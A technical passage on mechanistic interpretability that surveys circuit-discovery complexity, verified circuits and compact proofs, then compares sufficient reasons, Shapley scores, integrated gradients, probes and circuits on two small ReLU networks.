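*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the same search in ordinary feedforward networks. It defines a sufficient circuit as a set of connected neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own. A local circuit has to do this for one input or a finite set of known inputs, and a global circuit for every input.

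Even in the local case, which concerns a single input, finding a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons, or establishing that none exists, is NP-hard. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. For many circuit-finding problems like this one, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximations, including methods that would return a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

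Some problems belong to a still harder class, called $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" The search for a global circuit has this form, because a single set of neurons has to match the network on every input. Even if a program guessed the right neurons, it would still have to prove that they match the network on all inputs.

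Adolfi and colleagues therefore look for weaker goals that a program can reach quickly, such as quasi-minimality. Because the full network is faithful and the empty circuit is not, removing components one at a time in a fixed order must at some point turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. The last circuit before that removal is quasi-minimal. A program can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 components instead of 1,000.

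The circuit the program finds may be correct but of little use, because it can include every node in the network. On the six-node network, starting with $v_1$, the program tests removing the first three nodes and then $v_1$ alone. Both removals break the circuit, so it returns all six nodes and identifies $v_1$ as a breaking point.

Another of their definitions avoids having to choose between circuits. A necessary circuit consists of the neurons that every sufficient circuit contains, so any explanation must include them. A necessary circuit can be empty, as it is in the six-node network, where the circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ have no node in common.

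These are worst-case results, but Adolfi and colleagues argue that they help explain why heuristic searches find circuits that match a network on the test inputs but fail elsewhere. A local test takes less computation than a global one, but a circuit that passes it may not match the network on other inputs.

### Certifying a circuit over a region

Hadad and colleagues extend the guarantee from a list of inputs to a continuous region around them. They use a neural-network verifier, the same type of program that finds guaranteed explanations in terms of inputs. A verifier analyses one network at a time, so they combine the original network and a copy of the proposed circuit into a single network with a shared input. In the copy, everything outside the circuit has a fixed value. The verifier then looks for an input in the region on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$.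 If it proves that there is none, then

$$\left|f_G(z) - f_C(z)\right| \le \delta \qquad \text{for every input } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $f_G$ is the output of the full network and $f_C$ that of the circuit.

A second guarantee addresses the arbitrary choice of replacement values in an ablation. The researchers let the excluded components take any values they could have on some input in a region, instead of setting them to zero or to their averages. The combined network has two inputs, one for the circuit and one that determines the excluded activations. The verifier checks that no choice of the second input moves the circuit's output too far from the full network's.

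The researchers tested both guarantees on four small image networks, the largest with about 270,000 parameters. For each circuit, they used a batch of three images and compared their method with an ordinary greedy search that checked agreement only on those three. The table gives the results for the first guarantee, with excluded components set to zero.

| Task and number of components | Ordinary search: components kept | Ordinary search: circuits that hold over the region | Verified search: components kept | Time per verified circuit |
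|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing, 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

The ordinary search took less than a second in every case. The verified circuits all hold over their regions by construction, because the program removes a component only if the circuit passes verification without it. It is more informative to look at how often the ordinary circuits fail and how few extra components fix them. On the digits, the two kinds of circuit overlapped heavily. On average, about four neurons were only in the verified circuit and fewer than one was only in the ordinary circuit.

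The ordinary search was a weak baseline, however, because it used only three unaltered images. A search that also used slightly altered images would probably have found more robust circuits with little extra effort. Hadad and colleagues also excluded the 1% to 5% of batches in which the verifier could not determine within 45 seconds whether the ordinary circuit held.

Widening the region makes the guarantee stronger and the circuit larger. When each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.005, the verified circuits had an average of 14.5 of the network's 34 neurons. At 0.05, the average was 28.8. In the aircraft network, doubling the main experiment's radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average from 6.8 to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that includes almost the entire network is a poor explanation, even with a guarantee, because the full network always agrees with itself.

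The second guarantee has a similar drawback on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Circuits that hold for all the permitted replacement values kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took about 90 minutes each to find. Circuits found with zero or average replacement values were nearly as large, but only 46% and 33%, respectively, passed the check. On the digits, the verified circuits were slightly smaller than the others, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

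### When a greedy search can be trusted

The greedy search failed on the six-node network because adding a node can make a faithful circuit unfaithful, as adding $v_2$ to $\{v_1\}$ does. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if this can never happen, and prove that greedy search with such a test always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

Combining their two guarantees can make the test monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added. Suppose a circuit gives the right output whatever values the excluded components take. Adding an excluded component to the circuit restricts that component to its actual value, which the test has already covered, so the output stays within the tolerance. The argument requires the region for the replacement values to include the region for the inputs. It also requires that whenever two sets of components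 can each take certain values, some input gives them all those values together.

That last condition is hard to meet. In the step-unit XOR network, either hidden neuron can be off, but no input turns both off. Neurons in the same layer of a trained network receive the same inputs, so many of them are likely to constrain each other in this way.

The six-node network also violates the condition, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ always have the same value. Letting every excluded node vary independently would make the test monotonic. Any circuit that left out one of the first five nodes would then fail, and the only subset-minimal circuit would be the set $v_1$ to $v_5$. This stricter criterion makes the explanation unique and identifies the five nodes that affect the full network's output, but the explanation no longer shows that one node would be enough.

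Monotonic tests don't guarantee a unique circuit in general. If either of two backup components can switch on an OR gate, each is a subset-minimal circuit by itself.

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for the smallest circuit. With a monotonic test, a blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Sufficient and necessary reasons are related in the same way, but they consist of input values instead of components.

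A program can therefore collect small blocking sets and calculate the smallest number of components needed to include at least one from each. That number is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. On single digits, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some circuits from the greedy search matched the bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed the test.

### Short proofs and loose bounds

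Verified circuits are proved correct only near a few images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give proofs that cover every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

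The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so it reads mostly from larger numbers. It then copies what it reads to the output. The copying step may favour the wrong answer for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 inputs.

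Gross and colleagues then turned this account into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$. Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this type, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the amount of computation the program needs.

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Shorter proofs have to deal with many inputs at once. One of them considers only sequences with at most three different tokens and uses them to cover all the others. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so the researchers call it the cubic proof.

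| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct paths | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, below the 1.6% expected from random guessing.

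The bounds become loose because a proof must account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues in effect set the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage, which they call a pessimal ablation, rather than to zero or an average. For example, the order of the four numbers has little effect on these networks. Zeroing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order left the average accuracy almost unchanged, but the cubic proof still has to assume the worst order.

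Small unexplained parts can add up to a large loss. If 100 errors of equal size have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about ten times the size of one error. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum 100 times the size of one error. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors with no known structure as a key challenge for the approach. It would probably be worse in a network with many layers, where later components can amplify the errors of earlier ones.

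A short proof with a tight bound is good evidence for a mechanistic account, because such a proof only works if the account captures most of what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework for judging mechanistic explanations and includes compact proofs as one way to grade them. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs used more mechanistic understanding, and they also found suggestive evidence that more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds.

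A loose bound is harder to interpret, because the account may be wrong or the proof may have overestimated the effect of harmless noise. The theorem also concerns only accuracy, so a proof that runs the model on every input gives the best bound without any account of the mechanism.

### The score, the label and the interpretation

A logical circuit matches the network's label. Hadad and colleagues certify only that a circuit's score is close to the network's, which can be a much weaker guarantee. For example, the pass network for loans has the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(I + D - 1) - 0.5$. A circuit that leaves out the hidden neuron always gives −0.5, so it refuses every applicant. For inputs between 0 and 1, this differs from the true score by at most 1, so the circuit still passes with a tolerance of 1.

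In the main experiments, the tolerance was 2 for the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs and 5 for the traffic signs. It applied only to the score of the correct class, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class than the network does. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test on the digits that required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up. The verified circuits then had 12 neurons on average, and 73% of the ordinary circuits passed. Under this test, a third class could still overtake both.

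For a two-label network, a tolerance smaller than the absolute value of every score in the region would guarantee the label. But if the decision boundary passes through the region, the score is zero somewhere, so no positive tolerance is small enough. Snyder and Vishwanath's boundary-state circuits, by contrast, guarantee the label but not the score.

None of these certificates covers the names researchers give components. If a verifier approves the two hidden neurons of the XOR network, it approves them under all eight consistent mappings. In principle, a researcher could prove an interpretation separately by treating each neuron as a small classifier and showing that it matches its description on every input in the domain. Proving that a neuron computes $A$ OR $B$ requires checking four inputs. For the neuron that detects opening quotation marks in the sparse transformer, a program could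 at least define what counts as an opening quotation mark. But nobody has an exact definition of when a text is about Texas, so a verifier would have nothing to compare the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with.

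## What do the four approaches say about one small network?

On 0/1 inputs, networks A and B both output $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. They do so with different hidden neurons, two in A and three in B:

$$a_1 = R(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad a_2 = R(x_3 - x_1), \quad A = a_1 + a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$$b_1 = R(x_3), \quad b_2 = R(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1), \quad b_3 = R(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1), \quad B = b_1 + b_2 - b_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

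| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Label in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | True |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | True |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | False |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | True |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | True |

Most of the calculations below concern the last two rows, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Both inputs are labeled True and differ only in $x_3$. All eight inputs count as equally likely.

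### Sufficient reasons

At $(1,1,0)$, fixing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ leaves only the last two rows of the table, and both are True. No other pair of values guarantees True. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$ allows $(1,0,0)$, which is False, and fixing $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$ allows $(0,1,0)$, which is False. The same two counterexamples show that no single value is enough by itself. The only sufficient reason is therefore $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and $x_3$ is irrelevant to the decision.

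Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions like this one, which have exactly one sufficient reason. Under their definition, the label is True because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.

The input $(1,1,1)$ has a second sufficient reason, $x_2$ AND $x_3$, because $(0,1,1)$ is also True. The pair $x_1$ AND $x_3$ is not sufficient, because $(1,0,1)$ is False. Both reasons contain $x_2$, so changing $x_2$ alone makes the label False. Changing only $x_1$ or only $x_3$ leaves the label True, but changing both gives $(0,1,0)$, which is False.

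The decision at $(1,1,1)$ has two sufficient reasons, so no plain "because" statement can be made about it. Darwiche and Hirth also define a counterfactual version, which requires the changed input to have a single sufficient reason. For example, the label would stay True even if $x_3$ were 0, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1. The label would also stay True if $x_1$ were 0, but no such statement can be made for that change because $(0,1,1)$ has two sufficient reasons.

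The formula ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $x_3$) has no term for the reason $x_2$ AND $x_3$, so that reason is easy to miss. The same term was redundant in A's circuit on 0/1 inputs. Darwiche and Hirth warn that a formula without its redundant terms can give incomplete explanations, and here it would leave out one of two reasons.

All these results depend only on the labels, so they apply equally to A and B.

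### Attribution scores

A feature's Shapley score is a weighted average of how much revealing the feature changes $v$, the probability of True given the features revealed so far.

| Features revealed | $v$ at $(1,1,0)$ | $v$ at $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
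| all | 1 | 1 |

With three features, a change counts with weight 1/3 if the feature comes first or last, and with weight 1/6 for each way it can come second. At $(1,1,0)$ this gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

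$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = -\tfrac{1}{8}$$

The irrelevant feature $x_3$ gets a score of −1/8. Knowing only that $x_3$ is 0 lowers the probability of True from 1/2 to 1/4. The score is correct, but it describes an average over other inputs.

At $(1,1,1)$ the scores are 0, 3/8 and 1/8. Huang and Marques-Silva report the same scores for this function, with the features numbered differently. The mismatch is now reversed, since $x_1$ belongs to a sufficient reason but scores zero. Revealing $x_1$ raises $v$ by 1/4 after $x_2$ and lowers it by 1/4 after $x_3$, and these changes cancel. The corrected score of Létoffé and colleagues, which credits a feature for completing a sufficient set, gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at $(1,1,0)$ and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at $(1,1,1)$.

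An unpenalised LIME fit to all eight inputs gives even less information about $x_1$. The best linear approximation to the label is $\tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$. Although $x_1$ selects between the other two features, it gets a weight of zero at every input, because True is equally common whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1.

On 0/1 inputs, each network's score is its label minus 1/2, so none of the methods described so far can distinguish A from B. Integrated gradients can distinguish them because the line from the baseline to the input passes through fractional values.

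For network A, we use the input $(1,1,0)$ and the baseline $(0,0,0)$. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input is $(\alpha,\alpha,0)$. The neuron $a_1$ switches on halfway, and $a_2$ stays off. The slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so the attributions are $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$.

From the baseline $(0,0,1)$, the line is $(\alpha,\alpha,1-\alpha)$. During the first half, $a_2$ is on and has a slope of −1 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_3$. During the second half, $a_1$ is on. The two halves cancel for $x_1$, and $x_3$ gets −1/2 because it falls by 1 along the line. The result is $(0, 1/2, -1/2)$, which adds up to zero, as it should, because A's score is 0.5 at both ends.

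Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients and recommend a baseline with an output near zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1/2 to A's score puts it on that scale for 0/1 inputs, and the advice then excludes $(0,0,1)$, which A labels True. It still allows four baselines:

| Baseline labelled False | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
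| $(0,0,0)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the recommendation removes the attribution to $x_3$, but $x_1$ can receive anywhere from no credit to full credit. Each row correctly divides the change from a different starting point.

Network B has the same four rows as A, but from the excluded baseline $(0,0,1)$ its attributions are $(1/3, 1/3, -2/3)$ instead of A's $(0, 1/2, -1/2)$, because $b_1$ falls along the whole line and $b_2$ switches on only for the last third. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Integrated gradients meet this requirement, but the requirement doesn't apply to A and B because their scores match on all eight 0/1 inputs but not at every point between them.

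The two networks' attributions differ most at $(1,1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0,0)$. In network B, only $b_1$ is on along the line $(\alpha,\alpha,\alpha)$, so $x_3$ gets all the credit and the attributions are $(0,0,1)$. In network A, the attributions are $(1/2,1/2,0)$.

The result for A depends on a convention, though, because the sum that reaches $a_2$ is exactly zero along the whole line, and a ReLU has no well-defined slope at zero. Software usually sets the slope to 0. Setting it to 1 would give $(-1/2, 1/2, 1)$, which has the same total. The completeness proof assumes that slopes exist almost everywhere. They do in A's input space, but not at any point on this line.

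### Probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict $x_3$ from the hidden layer. In network A, the eight inputs produce only three hidden states.

| Hidden state $(a_1,a_2)$ | Inputs | Values of $x_3$ | Most a probe can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 000, 010, 100, 101 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| $(0,1)$ | 001, 011 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $(1,0)$ | 110, 111 | 0, 1 | 1 |

A probe makes the same prediction for identical activations, so no probe of any type can get more than 6 of the 8 inputs right. A threshold of 0.5 on $a_2$ gets 6 right. In network B, $b_1$ equals $x_3$, and a threshold on $b_1$ gets all 8 right.

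Both of the probe's mistakes on A's hidden layer are on inputs with $x_1 = 1$, where $x_3$ doesn't affect the label. The probe is right about all four inputs with $x_1 = 0$, where $x_3$ determines the label. The inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ have the same hidden state, so no probe of that layer can tell them apart. The network can't give them different labels either, because the hidden layer is the only route from the input to the output.

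A probe's success proves less than its failure, because a probe can succeed using information that the network ignores. If we add a third neuron, $R(x_3)$, to network A with an outgoing weight of zero, the best probe gets 8 of 8 right, as in B, but the network's scores don't change. Setting the new neuron to zero changes no label, whereas setting $b_1$ to zero in B changes three (at 001, 011 and 111).

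A more sensitive measure than accuracy would not reveal the difference, because the added neuron and $b_1$ have identical activations on every input. Probes that read only one of them will get identical results by any such measure, including description length, which can expose a probe that mostly memorises. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which probes had similar accuracy on a real task and a control task, 97.5% and 91.9%, but describing the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control task.

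Something similar happens in trained networks. Ravichander and colleagues could read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from networks that didn't need this information for their task, as they could with tense.

### Mechanistic circuits

Setting $a_2$ to zero leaves $a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is positive only at 110 and 111. This one-neuron circuit disagrees with the full network at 001 and 011, so its circuit error is 2/8, or 1/4. Replacing $a_2$ with its average of 1/4 gives the same labels as setting it to zero.

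If we ablate $a_1$ instead, the remaining circuit also agrees with the full network on 6 of 8 inputs, failing at 110 and 111. The first circuit computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, the second computes $x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$, and the full network computes the OR of the two. The two circuits share no neurons and never both output True on the same input, but a researcher who accepted any circuit with an error of up to 1/4 would have to accept both.

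A circuit for a single decision is easier to find. At $(1,1,1)$, each network has one active neuron, and it passes the usual tests. Keeping only that neuron reproduces the score of 0.5 exactly, and ablating it makes the label False. In A this neuron is $a_1$, which receives $x_1$ and $x_2$, and in B it is $b_1$, which receives only $x_3$.

B's output at $(1,1,1)$ depends on $x_2$ as well as $x_3$. At $(1,0,1)$, $b_1$ is just as active, but $b_3$ cancels it and B outputs False. At $(1,1,1)$, $b_3$ is inactive because $x_2$ is 1, and B outputs True. The one-neuron circuit is faithful at $(1,1,1)$, but it leaves out $b_3$, so it doesn't show why $x_2$ matters.

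Checking a region around the input would not necessarily catch this. If all three inputs stay between 0.9 and 1, the score of the circuit with only $b_1$ differs from B's by at most 0.1, so a verifier like the one Hadad and colleagues used would certify the circuit at a tolerance of 0.1. Their definition also allows several regions at once. Adding one around $(1,0,1)$ would make the circuit fail, but the researcher has to know to include it.

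The same problem occurs in language models. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, Ameisen and colleagues note that their attribution graphs show only active features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" switch off when the model recognises a name, so explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why those features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Comparing $(1,1,1)$ with $(1,0,1)$ exposes $b_3$ in the same way. With tens of millions of inactive features, it is hard to know which comparison to make.

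The silent neurons also connect the mechanisms to the two sufficient reasons at $(1,1,1)$.

| Values fixed at 1 | What keeps A's score at 0.5 | What keeps B's score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $a_1$ is 1 whatever $x_3$ is | $b_1$ is 1 if $x_3$ is 1, and $b_2$ is 1 if it is 0 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | $a_1$ is 1 if $x_1$ is 1, and $a_2$ is 1 if it is 0 | $b_1$ is 1 whatever $x_1$ is |

Each sufficient reason relies on a single neuron in one network and on one of two neurons, depending on the input, in the other. The list of sufficient reasons doesn't show this difference, and it can't be found from the decision function.

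Because $b_1$ and $b_2$ take turns being active, an irrelevant feature can have a large effect inside network B. At $(1,1,0)$, $b_2$ is active. Changing $x_3$ to 1 switches $b_2$ off and $b_1$ on, so the label stays True. But if a researcher patches only $b_2$ with its value from $(1,1,1)$, the score falls to −0.5 and the label becomes False, even though the network labels both inputs True and they differ only in an irrelevant feature.

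### Which disagreements are conflicts?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations conflicting if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. Explanations with different goals can coexist. By this standard, A's two one-neuron circuits conflict, because both are supposed to reproduce A's labels on the same eight inputs using a subset of its neurons, but they attribute those labels to different rules. The full table resolves the conflict by showing that neither circuit reproduces all eight labels.

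Most of the other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. At $(1,1,0)$, $x_3$ is irrelevant because changing the label never requires changing $x_3$, alone or with other inputs. Its Shapley score is −1/8 because knowing its value shifts an average. Both results are correct, as are the attributions from different baselines. The integrated gradients of A and B at $(1,1,1)$ are also consistent, since they describe two networks that behave differently along the line.

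Results conflict when someone restates one kind as another. At $(1,1,1)$, it is correct to say that neuron $b_1$ produced the True output. Saying that $x_3 = 1$ guarantees True contradicts the sufficient reasons, and it is false because the output at $(1,0,1)$ is False. It is also correct that a probe can read $x_3$ from the added neuron, but the claim that A uses that neuron to decide conflicts with the ablation result, since ablating the neuron changes nothing.

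### Between 0 and 1

At $(0.5, 0.1, 0.9)$, the networks themselves disagree:

$$A = R(-0.4) + R(0.4) - 0.5 = -0.1, \qquad B = R(0.9) + R(-1.3) - R(0.3) - 0.5 = 0.1$$

A's label is False and B's is True. This is a conflict between the two decision functions, and no choice of explanation method can remove it. The circuits that Snyder and Vishwanath derive from the weights reproduce it correctly, because they are exact on all real inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, they simplify to

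$$A:\ [x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5]\ \text{OR}\ [x_3 - x_1 \ge 0.5]\ \text{OR}\ [x_2 + x_3 \ge 1.5]$$

$$B:\ [x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5]\ \text{OR}\ \left([x_3 \ge 0.5]\ \text{AND}\ [x_1 - x_2 \le 0.5]\right)$$

Any input in this range that satisfies A's circuit also satisfies B's. A's label is True on 7/24 of the cube's volume and B's is True on 1/2, so the labels disagree on 5/24 of the volume, or about 21%. Wherever they disagree, A's label is False and B's is True.

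Some of the earlier results still hold after the change of domain. Fixing $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ or $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ still guarantees True in both networks when the remaining input can take any value from 0 to 1. The proof that A and B are equivalent covered every input in the original domain, but they are not equivalent on the new one.
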